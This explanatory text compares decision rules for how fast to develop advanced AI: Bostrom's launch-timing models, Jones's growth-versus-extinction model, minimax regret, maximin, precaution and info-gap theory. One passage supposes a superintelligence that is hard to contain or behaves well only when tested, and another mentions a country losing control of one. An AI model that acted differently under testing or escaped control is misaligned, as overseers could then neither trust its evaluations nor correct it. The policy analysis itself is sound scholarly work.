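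Bostrom's second model therefore lets the launch date vary. It works like Binder's, except that the background risk is each person's own chance of dying, which Bostrom sets at 2.5% a year. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this change shortens the best wait from 38 years to 9.4 and raises the AI risk at launch from 0.9% to 19%. In the running example, 22% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. For someone who counts only those people and expects superintelligence to give them very long lives, that is far above the 2.8% loss beyond which Slow is no longer the better choice.

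His formula gives these waits, in years:

| Initial AI risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

At an initial risk of 50%, an early launch is best if safety improves either very slowly or very quickly. If it improves by 1% a year, waiting barely reduces the risk, while 2.5% of people die annually. If it improves by 90% a year, most of the danger is gone within two years, so waiting longer adds little. The longest wait, under ten years, comes when safety improves by about 8% a year. At an initial risk of 10%, the median researcher's estimate, waiting is worthwhile only if safety improves by at least about 20% a year.

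Some of these answers depend heavily on how people value future life. With 50% risk, 1% progress and no discounting, the best course is to launch at once. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years, because distant centuries count for little while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, immediate launch is best again. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying now. When Bostrom allows for this risk aversion, immediate launch is best in fewer cases and the waits get longer.

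The advice to reach the capability quickly and then pause comes from a version of the model in which safety progress is uneven. Researchers have to work on weaker substitutes until the system exists, when they can study it directly and use its abilities in their own research. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months after it arrives, fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. Under this assumption, extra time is most valuable for safety work just after the capability arrives, so hurrying through the years before can be worthwhile. The advice depends on that assumption. If the system were hard to contain while researchers studied it, or if it behaved well only when tested, the period just after its arrival would be less productive and more dangerous.

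The waits also lengthen if something other than superintelligence lowers people's risk of death. Suppose a medical breakthrough were about to cut age-related decline by 90%. Bostrom estimates that waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does today. He regards such a breakthrough as more plausible if advanced AI is still decades away.

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a given test 30% of the time. The best strategy is then to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than to set a launch date in advance. It is hard to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk with such tests, but they can be used to identify systems that are almost certain to cause catastrophe.

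All these results assume a pause that works as intended, and Bostrom lists many ways it might not. Development could move to covert programmes or, under a national security exemption, to the military. He thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced international ban has no such limit and could become permanent, in which case choosing Slow would mean losing the benefits of superintelligence altogether.

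### Objections to counting only existing people

A person-affecting view gives weight only to people who exist or will exist whatever we decide. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom adopts such a view, since Bostrom's earlier work on the vast number of possible future people helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Longtermism favours even long delays if they make extinction less likely, so under it the best level of risk at which to launch AI is much closer to Binder's 0.9% than to 19%.

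Bostrom acknowledges the restriction and leaves the other perspective to later work. In replies to readers online, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixture, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they weighed all possible future people equally. This is a fair description of governments, but it isn't enough to support the model, because a voter can care less about future generations than about people alive now and still care whether there are any.

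A second objection, from Häggström, is that most existing people want more than a long and pleasant life. He expects that they would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but he finds that it roughly cancels out, since the old care about grandchildren who have time to wait and the young care about grandparents who don't. This covers only concern for the living, but many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and that wish is purely a reason to avoid extinction.

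Häggström also asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient with heart disease decides only for himself, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, and people's interests differ. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country loses little by waiting, but Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best launch date forward.

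Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a "motte-and-bailey tactic", in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom's numbers hold whether or not that criticism is fair, but they depend on his premise, and a reader who rejects it has no reason to adopt the dates.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

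*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with a simple economic model that leaves out the possibility of longer lives. AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, but each year of use also carries a fixed chance of extinction, so society must choose when to stop.

The answer depends on how much people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. In the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the limit is ten, so society should keep using the AI until it is rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With a risk of 2%, the limit is five, which the ratio already exceeds, so society should not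 use the AI at all. Jones says that both risk figures are made up, but few experts could tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, and that difference determines whether society should use the AI.

How long society should keep using the AI at a 1% annual risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), the ratio climbs slowly, so society would use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Many economists think extra income loses value faster than that, so that well-being approaches a ceiling. The usual measure is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when it would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk of extinction.

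Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start and allows AI to extend life. The figures below are the highest extinction risks worth taking for 10% annual growth.

| Risk aversion | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption raises the 4.9% only to 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling. Halving the death rate, which in the model extends life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the figure far more. Extra years of life are measured in the same units as the risk of death, and they don't lose value as extra consumption does. This is also why Bostrom's thresholds are so high.

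Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only raises consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk, because more is lost if humanity ends. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all later generations would live longer. This second result assumes that people would otherwise never get the longer lives. If slower development would deliver them a few decades later, much of the reason for taking the risk disappears.

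Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds both. After correcting an error in the code, Houlden found that some pause is best for certain input values. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner also weigh growth against extinction and find cases in which people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

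Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. An individual's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, and that adopting their view would lower the acceptable level of risk.

### How speed can lower total risk

In the model so far, going faster means accepting more danger from AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this trade-off is often an illusion. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk is then the sum of these yearly risks. A world that moves through the dangerous levels twice as fast spends half as long at each, so it runs half the total risk, even though the yearly risk may rise sooner.

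Stopping does not help in this model, because any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe. Long-term survival requires technology that drives the yearly risk towards zero. Acceleration brings that technology closer if it lies ahead, and does no harm if it doesn't, because catastrophe is then certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

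Growing wealth strengthens the argument, because richer people value extra consumption less and survival more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk may then follow a Kuznets curve, rising at first and later falling. In a numerical example with a current risk of 0.1% a year and a 65% chance of long-term survival, jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect depends on the same measure of risk aversion as in Jones's model. If that measure is below 1, people never give up enough consumption to make long-term survival possible.

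The analysis so far concerns state risk, but AI risk is mostly a step risk. For step risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed on total risk depends on how yearly danger changes with speed. If doubling the number of experiments per year doubles the yearly danger, speed doesn't change total risk, because the same experiments happen eventually. Going faster raises total risk if the yearly danger more than doubles, and lowers it if the danger less than doubles. Good policy can strengthen the case for speed, because some safeguards, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases, cost the same whether they protect against ten risky biology projects or one.

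If AI systems compress several generations of models into one year, people will have less time to learn from one before building the next, which could make each step more dangerous than it would have been at a slower pace. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* still concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high. But according to a passage quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), that rate can be finite if faster experimentation raises danger more than proportionally, so growth can be too fast as well as too slow.

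The argument also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which one factor makes the world more dangerous as it advances, while protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule. Speeding up only the dangerous factor can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. In the running example, *r* is likewise above zero only if the passage of time improves safety in ways that capability alone would not, so a delay would achieve nothing if safety research sped up exactly in step with capability.

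Other critics have questioned whether the curve ever turns down. The philosopher Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version made consumption the source of danger, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself (*Summary: High risk, low reward*). The 2024 version makes the yearly risk depend directly on technology, which its authors believe answers his objection.

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argues that if risk is low today but would rise to a high peak as technology advances, it may be better to stay at the current level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure success by the chance of surviving indefinitely, and staying at the current level always fails by that standard. But at a yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity would survive for an expected thousand years, and someone who cared mainly about the next few centuries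 could reasonably prefer that to advancing rapidly through a period of high risk.

Wealth also brings this benefit only if governments respond to it by spending more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy is optimal by the planner's own standards, and they concede that bad enough policy could reverse their result. Much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner, so they do not offer the result as a reason to leave dangerous technologies unregulated.

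## Minimax regret and other worst-case rules

Averaging over the ranges favoured Slow, but it required a probability for every value of AI risk and delay risk. Around 1950, statisticians and economists proposed several rules that require no probabilities, only a list of possible futures and the result of each option in each future.

### Three rules and their choices

Write *S*(*a*, *f*) for the chance of survival under option *a* in future *f*. Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s, scores each option by its worst future and picks the option with the highest score:

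maximise over *a*: min over *f* of *S*(*a*, *f*)

Savage's minimax regret looks at mistakes instead. In the same notation, with *b* ranging over all the options, regret is

*R*(*a*, *f*) = max over *b* of *S*(*b*, *f*) − *S*(*a*, *f*)

and the rule is to

minimise over *a*: max over *f* of *R*(*a*, *f*)

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between hope and fear, in which a weight α between 0 and 1 measures pessimism:

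maximise over *a*: α × (worst *S* of *a*) + (1 − α) × (best *S* of *a*)

With α at 1 this is maximin.

In the running example, *p* ranges from 0.1% to 50%, *q* from 0.01% to 10%, and *r* is one half. Fast's lowest survival chance is 0.500, when AI risk is 50%. Slow's lowest is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, when both risks are at their highest, so Slow is the maximin choice.

Fast has its largest regret, 0.250, when AI risk is 50% and delay is almost harmless. Fast gives a chance of 0.500 in that case, and Slow would have given 0.750. Slow has its largest regret, 0.099, when AI risk is 0.1% and delay risk is 10%. Slow gives 0.900 in that case, and Fast would have given 0.999. Slow's largest regret is smaller, so minimax regret also picks Slow.

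If *q* can be as high as 30%, Slow's largest regret rises to 0.299 while Fast's stays at 0.250, so minimax regret switches to Fast. Maximin still favours Slow, by 0.525 to 0.500. The two rules disagree whenever the highest delay risk is between about 25% and 33%. This is because maximin compares the options only where AI risk is severe, which is where delay helps most, while minimax regret also considers the case where AI is harmless and waiting ten years adds risk for no benefit. Averaging on a log scale would still favour Slow, by 92.4% to 92.0%, so minimax regret accepts more AI risk here than averaging does, despite its reputation for caution.

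The answer depends on the upper limits of the two ranges. The table varies these limits while keeping *r* at one half and the lower limits unchanged. Its smaller upper limits are estimates given earlier. For AI risk, they are the median researcher's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, and for delay risk, the 0.9% derived from Ord.

| Highest *p* | Highest *q* | Fast's largest regret | Slow's largest regret | Minimax regret picks | Maximin picks |
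|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.250 | 0.099 | Slow | Slow |
| 50% | 30% | 0.250 | 0.299 | Fast | Slow |
| 10% | 10% | 0.050 | 0.099 | Fast | Fast |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.050 | 0.008 | Slow | Slow |
| 0.38% | 0.9% | 0.002 | 0.008 | Fast | Fast |

Fast's largest regret is close to *r* times the highest *p*, and Slow's is close to the highest *q*, so minimax regret depends almost entirely on the highest values of *p* and *q*. Raising the lowest AI risk from 0.1% to 1%, for example, would lower Slow's largest regret in the first row only from 0.099 to about 0.095. A decision maker who adopts the rule to avoid arguing about probabilities will still have to argue about the highest credible values of *p* and *q*.

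Adding *r* as a third uncertain number can make minimax regret and maximin swap choices. If *r* ranges from 20% to 91%, as in the earlier table of estimates, and *q* goes up to 30%, Fast's largest regret rises to 0.455. This occurs where delay would have worked best, and it is well above Slow's 0.300, so minimax regret picks Slow again. Slow's worst future is one where delay barely works. Its survival chance there is 0.42, below Fast's 0.500, so maximin now picks Fast. The reversal matters to anyone who wants a worst-case rule because it sounds prudent, since these are the two best-known ones.

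Hurwicz's rule adds little when only survival counts. The probability of survival in each option's best future is 0.9990 for Fast and 0.9994 for Slow, so optimism gives no reason to prefer Fast. When *r* is one half, Slow scores higher at every α, whether the maximum *q* is 10% or 30%. The rule becomes more interesting once the benefits of early AI are included.

### An option that nobody chooses

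Suppose governments had another option, Halt, which stops the development of advanced AI altogether. Halt removes all AI risk but doubles delay risk, because people go without the protection of advanced AI for longer. The chance of survival is then 1 − 2*q*. With *q* up to 30%, the largest regrets are as follows.

| | Without Halt | With Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Slow | 0.299 | 0.299 |
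| Halt | – | 0.599 |

If AI risk is 50% and delay risk is tiny, Halt makes survival almost certain, so Fast now falls short of the best option by 0.500. Slow falls short by 0.250 in that future, which is still less than the regret it already had elsewhere. Minimax regret therefore switches from Fast to Slow, although Halt has the largest regret of the three. Stranger still, Fast beats Slow when they are the only two options, and it beats Halt when those are the only two, but it loses when all three are available. (With *q* only up to 10%, both minimax regret and maximin would choose Halt itself, partly because the example gives no value to anything that advanced AI would provide besides survival.)

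The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this behaviour in 1954 because, if someone prefers Fast to Slow, adding an option they don't want should not reverse that preference. Economists call this principle independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that when minimax regret compares options two at a time, it can also produce a cycle, preferring *y* to *x*, *z* to *y* and *x* to *z*.

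They also prove that if an option is the single best one in at least one future, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding an invented option with suitable costs. This matters when firms submit their own projects to a planner. In the debate on pace, a campaigner who wants Slow would gain by keeping a total ban among the options, even if she opposed the ban.

The trick has limits here, because survival can't exceed 100%, whereas costs in the proof can fall as far as necessary. With *q* up to 10%, no invented option could make the rule choose Fast. Such an option would have to give Slow a regret above 0.250 in some future where Fast does better than Slow, but Slow's chance of survival is above 81% in all those futures, so its regret stays below 0.19.

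One reply to Chernoff is that a new option can be informative even if nobody takes it, because it changes what was achievable. In 2011 the economist Jörg Stoye gave eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. One is a weaker form of Chernoff's principle. It applies only when, in every future, at least one existing option does as well as the new one or better. Adding the new option must then not change the choice, unless the new option is itself chosen. Halt beats both Fast and Slow when AI risk is high and delay risk is low, so Stoye's axioms allow adding it to change the choice.

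This reply is convincing if governments could enforce a halt. If they couldn't, Halt should be excluded from the options, because Fast's extra regret comes from comparing it with an outcome nobody could have achieved. An analyst using the rule therefore has to determine what governments can do before comparing the options. That is one of the main points in dispute, since people disagree about whether even a ten-year slowdown is enforceable.

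Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option in each future instead of the best, so that a single extreme option has less influence. This doesn't help in the running example, where adding Halt still moves the choice from Fast to Slow. With only Fast and Slow, the median is halfway between them, so every regret is half as large as before and Fast still wins when *q* goes up to 30%. Once Halt is added, Slow is not the worst option in any future, so its regret against the median is never above zero and it wins.

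Other regret-based repairs face a general obstacle. Anderson and Zachary consider rules that combine the regrets from different futures continuously, never reward more regret, and compare at least three options. They show that any such rule that also obeys Chernoff's principle is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Keeping regret while avoiding menu effects therefore requires bringing probabilities back.

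Maximin has no menu problem, because each option's worst future is the same whatever else is available, but one terrible future can determine its choice. If humanity had a 2% chance of survival under Slow and a 1% chance under Fast in such a future, maximin would pick Slow for that one-point difference, even if Fast did far better in every other future. Such a future has little effect on minimax regret, because the choice makes little difference there. Anderson and Zachary compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures, with costs drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Picking the option with the lowest maximum cost gave an average cost of 0.343, while minimax regret gave 0.329, a modest advantage on problems that included no catastrophes.

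### Mixing the options

The economist Charles Manski has argued that a planner using minimax regret often doesn't have to choose one option for everyone. A health service that doesn't know which of two treatments is better can give one to some patients and the other to the rest. This avoids giving everyone the worse treatment and lets the service learn by comparing the results.

Suppose the planner gives Slow a weight *w* and Fast the remaining 1 − *w*. If Fast was the mistake, only the share 1 − *w* suffers the loss of 0.250. If Slow was the mistake, only the share *w* suffers the loss of 0.099. The largest regret is smallest when these are equal:

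(1 − *w*) × 0.250 = *w* × 0.099

This gives a weight of 72% on Slow and a largest regret of 0.071, compared with 0.099 for Slow alone. With *q* up to 30%, the weight on Slow falls to 46% and the largest regret is 0.136, about half that of Fast alone.

A health service can split its thousands of patients between two treatments, but splitting the world between fast and slow AI development would not contain the risks. If one country develops AI quickly while another waits, and the fast country loses control of a superintelligence, the slow one suffers too. Setting different paces for different kinds of AI is more practical. Governments might let developers of medical tools proceed while holding back automated AI research. This can be a good policy, but it does not give 72% of humanity one fate and 28% another, so an analyst would have to treat it as a new option and estimate its risks separately.

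The weights can also be read as a lottery, with a 72% chance of choosing Slow and a 28% chance of choosing Fast. Before the draw, expected regret is at most 0.071 in every future. After it, the world follows one pace, and regret may again be as high as 0.250. Lotteries make most sense against an opponent who would exploit a predictable choice. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, study games in which players know what the others might want but have no probabilities for it. They prove that if every player minimises their largest regret, a finite game always has an equilibrium when players may randomise, but may have none when they can't. The difficulty of alignment is not an opponent that could exploit a predictable choice, since it will be the same whatever governments decide.

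An intermediate pace differs from the lottery because the risks of a seven-year delay are not an average of the risks of no delay and a ten-year delay. Suppose delay risk is the same each year and AI risk falls by the same proportion each year, reaching half its original level after ten years. A delay of a little over six and a half years then has a largest regret of about 0.067, which is slightly lower than the lottery's, and the pace isn't chosen at random. But if nearly all the safety gains come in the last three years, a delay of that length adds most of the delay risk and leaves AI risk about where it was. Its largest regret would be at least as high as Fast's. The AI Futures Project's argument that months gained late in the takeoff are the most valuable gives some reason to worry about this. An intermediate pace therefore needs its own justification, separate from the calculation for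 the lottery.

### Regret in climate and energy planning

Planners have applied minimax regret to real decisions in climate and energy policy. *Minimax Regret Strategies for Greenhouse Gas Abatement* (1997), by Richard Loulou and Amit Kanudia, applies it to Québec's energy system. In the paper, planners have to invest before they learn, in 2012, how strict a limit on carbon dioxide they will face. The limit would hold average emissions from 1990 to 2030 at the 1990 level or at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% below it. After 2012 the planners can adapt, starting from whatever they have already built.

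Loulou and Kanudia compared seven plans. Five each assumed that one of the limits was certain, one minimised expected cost if the five limits were equally likely, and one minimised the largest regret. *Optimal Investment Strategy Under Uncertainty in the Belgian Energy System* (Aertsens, Proost and Van Regemorter, 1999) reproduces the costs. The percentages below are shares of the lowest expected cost.

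| Plan until 2012 | Largest regret | Expected cost above the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no cut below 1990 | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| Assume a 10% cut | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Assume a 20% cut | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Assume a 30% cut | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Assume a 40% cut | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Minimise expected cost | 0.28% | 0 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 0.26% | 0.002% |

Preparing for no cut and then facing a 40% cut costs twelve times as much as the opposite mistake, so the last two plans both prepare for fairly strict limits. The minimax-regret plan has almost identical regret at the two extremes, just as the weights in the mixture balanced the two mistakes about pace.

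In Québec the choice of method made almost no difference, because both methods avoided betting on a single future, and nearly all the savings came from that. But the planners there could choose any level of effort, knew when they would learn the answer, and could still adapt afterwards. Even the worst mistake cost less than a tenth of the total. A catastrophe from AI leaves nobody to revise the plan, so the Québec result is weak evidence about whether the two methods would agree on pace.

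Loulou and Kanudia also found that the minimax-regret plan depended only on the two extreme limits, not on the three between them. Aertsens and colleagues conclude that the rule suits cases where planners know the extremes fairly well but are unsure about the middle. If the extremes are the uncertain part, they recommend using probabilities instead. By that test, minimax regret is a poor fit for choosing the pace of AI development, because people dispute the highest credible values of AI risk and delay risk.

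Electricity planners call the rule least worst regret, and *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) describes it as often used in practice. In Great Britain the system operator recommends each year how much generating capacity the government should secure for a future winter, weighing the risk of power cuts against the waste of unneeded capacity. Anderson and Zachary reworked the 2015 recommendation, which put the cost of unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. The operator had prepared 19 scenarios, five of them major, for the winter of 2019–20. Two minor scenarios, the most and least demanding of the 19, determined the result of 47.8 gigawatts. Changing the other 17 would not have affected it, as long as they stayed between those two.

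They prove that this is typical. If the cost curves are suitably smooth and bowl-shaped, a choice of *n* quantities depends on at most *n* + 1 scenarios. The choice of a single quantity, such as capacity or the length of a delay, therefore depends on at most two. The result doesn't apply to choices among separate options or projects, where more scenarios can matter.

The system operator, now called NESO, defended the rule in its *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, which concerns investment in transmission lines. Weighting scenarios by probability requires someone to supply the probabilities, and even honest experts differ by background. A gas shipper would probably consider a low-carbon future less likely than an offshore wind developer would. Polling many experts only shifts the disagreement to who should be polled. The argument applies just as well to the pace of AI development,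 with an AI company and a safety campaigner in place of the gas shipper and the wind developer.

The energy regulator, Ofgem, had the opposite worry, that a single very green scenario might cause the rule to recommend lines nobody would need. NESO agreed this could happen and added two checks. A committee would examine recommendations that were not clear-cut, and analysts would calculate how probable a scenario would have to be to justify the investment. The same calculation can be done for pace. If only the two futures that produce the largest regrets are considered, with *q* up to 10%, Slow has the better expected result when the future with high AI risk and harmless delay is at least 28% likely relative to the other. With *q* up to 30%, the figure is 54%. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 28%.

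In *CSNP*, a note for NESO, the statisticians Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) reject the main argument for the rule. They call its objectivity "illusory" because the answer depends crucially on which scenarios the analyst includes, and the rule can't give a scenario partial influence. They recommend assigning probabilities to the scenarios and then testing whether the decision survives changes to them. NESO has since completed a project that recommends this approach instead of least worst regret for planning the transmission network.

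Britain still uses the rule to set capacity targets, with a correction. As analysts moved more of the uncertainty into statistical simulations, fewer separate scenarios remained for the regret calculation. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), NESO added 0.4 gigawatts to the rule's result to keep its advice as cautious as in earlier years. It recommended buying 5.0 gigawatts, including this addition, in the auction held a year before the winter of 2027–28. The officials evidently knew how cautious they wanted to be before they applied the rule, and adjusted the result to match. A government using the rule to set the pace of AI could likewise choose the highest values of *p* and *q* with the conclusion already in mind.

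Robust decision making also measures regret, but over hundreds or thousands of futures, so the worst one need not decide the matter.

### Precaution when both options may be catastrophic

Regulators usually discuss worst cases under the name of precaution. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) examines American guidance from 2003 on how agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. Under the guidance, an agency that can't attach probabilities to the outcomes should describe several scenarios, but there are no instructions for constructing them or using them to reach a decision. Farber, a legal scholar, thinks this gap is most serious for unprecedented catastrophes, such as runaway AI.

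Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, is a leading critic of the precautionary principle but makes an exception for catastrophes. Farber sets out three versions of Sunstein's proposal. Under the mildest, regulators would take even very unlikely catastrophes into account. Under a stricter version, they would pay for a margin of safety, as people pay for insurance, and the size of the margin would depend on its price. Under the strictest, which Sunstein thinks sometimes makes sense, they would identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Sunstein has since endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, with limits on when to use it.

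The usual limits on using maximin come from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The choice of pace meets the first condition. It fails the second for anyone who puts much value on earlier cures for disease. The third condition poses the biggest problem, because both Fast and Slow can end in catastrophe.

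A principle that forbids any option with a possible catastrophe would therefore forbid both paces. Sunstein has long made this complaint about strong versions of the precautionary principle, and it applies to the three catastrophe versions too, since each gives a government reason to worry about both AI and delay. The comparison with insurance also fails, because insuring a house against fire doesn't make a flood more likely. Defenders of precaution could reply that the burden of proof should fall on the new technology. That would settle the choice in favour of Slow, but it gives a death from delay less weight than a death from AI, and many people would want a reason for that.

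In the running example, maximin and minimax regret give an answer by comparing how bad the two dangers are. This comparison is possible only because each future already includes a probability of survival. If each future instead specified the final outcome, the worst outcome would be extinction under both options, so maximin would rate them equal. Minimax regret would also rate them equal, because each option leads to extinction in a future where the other would have saved humanity. Decision makers can therefore get an answer from these rules only if they accept statements such as "if alignment is hard, AI risk is 50%", even while refusing to say how likely alignment is to be hard.

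Farber sees several attractions in α-maxmin, a rule similar to Hurwicz's. An agency using it calculates the expected result under each competing model and takes a weighted average of the best and the worst, with α as the weight on the worst. If one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another $10 billion, an agency that is neutral about ordinary risk and sets α at 0.8 would treat the expected harm as $8.2 billion. Farber calls this approach the α-precautionary principle, because it also guards against losing the best case.

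This affects the choice of pace once early AI has benefits besides survival. Suppose ten years of delay lose 5% of the value of surviving, and *q* goes up to 10%. Slow's best case then falls to 0.949 and its worst to 0.641, compared with 0.999 and 0.500 for Fast, so Slow is better when α is above 0.26. Averaging on a log scale favours Fast with this loss from delay, so even a moderate pessimist would disagree with the average. Someone with a low α would also favour Fast, because of the benefits of early AI, which maximin leaves out.

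Farber's case for giving extra weight to the worst model rests partly on a familiar experiment. Most people prefer to bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls rather than on one whose proportions are unknown, whichever colour they have to bet on. Farber thinks this aversion can be reasonable outside the laboratory, because when two models of a situation disagree completely, the situation may differ from both in a way nobody has thought of. But in the choice of pace, both options are like the unknown urn, because nobody has a tested model of what superintelligence would do or of how the world would fare during a decade of waiting for it.

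An advantage of α-maxmin is that officials must state publicly which best and worst cases they consider plausible and how pessimistic to be in weighing them. For AI risk, choosing the worst case is the hardest part. If officials accept the 0.9% derived from Ord as the highest credible delay risk and expect delay to halve AI risk, minimax regret favours Slow once they treat an AI risk above 1.7% as plausible. The superforecasters' estimate is below that threshold, and the median AI researcher's is well above it.

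## Info-gap theory: how wrong the estimates can be

Minimax regret and maximin both depend on the highest credible values of AI risk and delay risk, and people dispute those values. Info-gap theory doesn't use these values. It favours the option that can tolerate the largest error in the best estimates.

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed the theory for problems in which nobody can name a meaningful worst case. One of his reasons is that people act on what they know, and nobody can know today what they will find out tomorrow. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) concludes that even probabilistic models therefore can't fully predict how people will behave. This applies to the pace of AI development, because what safety researchers learn in the next five years will change what companies and governments do, and no predictive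 model built now includes those findings.

### Three parts and two functions

An info-gap analysis has three parts, which *Managing innovation dilemmas* (Ben-Haim, 2019) describes without mathematics. The system model gives the outcome of each option for any values of the uncertain quantities. In the running example, this is the two survival formulas. The uncertainty model is a family of nested sets of possible values, the smallest of which contains only the best estimate. The size of a set is its horizon of uncertainty, and the analyst does not have to specify how large the true horizon is. The performance requirement is the result an option must achieve, such as a total risk of catastrophe of at most 10%.

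Write *C*(*a*, *f*) for the total risk of catastrophe under option *a* in future *f*, *U*(*k*) for the set of futures within horizon *k* of the best estimate, and *c* for the highest risk the decision maker will tolerate. The robustness of an option is then

*K*(*a*, *c*) = the largest *k* such that *C*(*a*, *f*) ≤ *c* for every *f* in *U*(*k*)

Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so here the sets do eventually stop growing. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* treats this as harmless because the limit comes from the definition of probability, not from knowledge about the event.

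Robustness falls as the requirement tightens. A larger set includes worse futures, and a lower *c* makes more of them unacceptable, so the largest set free of failures shrinks. If the decision maker demands exactly the result that the best estimates predict, any unfavourable error breaks the requirement. Ben-Haim uses this to argue against choosing the option with the best predicted outcome. He recommends aiming for a result that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, and then choosing the option that can withstand the most error and still achieve it.

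Errors can also be favourable. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, therefore pairs robustness with a second function for windfalls, which he later called opportuneness. If *w* is a hoped-for level of risk, better than the estimates predict, the function is

*W*(*a*, *w*) = the smallest *k* such that *C*(*a*, *f*) ≤ *w* for at least one *f* in *U*(*k*)

A low value of the windfall function is good, because a small favorable error in the estimates would be enough for a windfall. The function shows only that a windfall is possible, whereas robustness guarantees an acceptable outcome as long as the errors stay within its horizon.

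### Fast and Slow under growing error

There appears to be no published info-gap analysis of the pace of AI development. Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*, a list of work on the theory's foundations, includes none. The most similar work is a group of models from 2026 that calculate the lowest productivity of safety work at which a guarantee still holds. Outside AI, Regan and colleagues (2005) used info-gap theory to reanalyse a conservation decision from the 1980s, allowing for errors in both the probabilities and the values placed on the outcomes.

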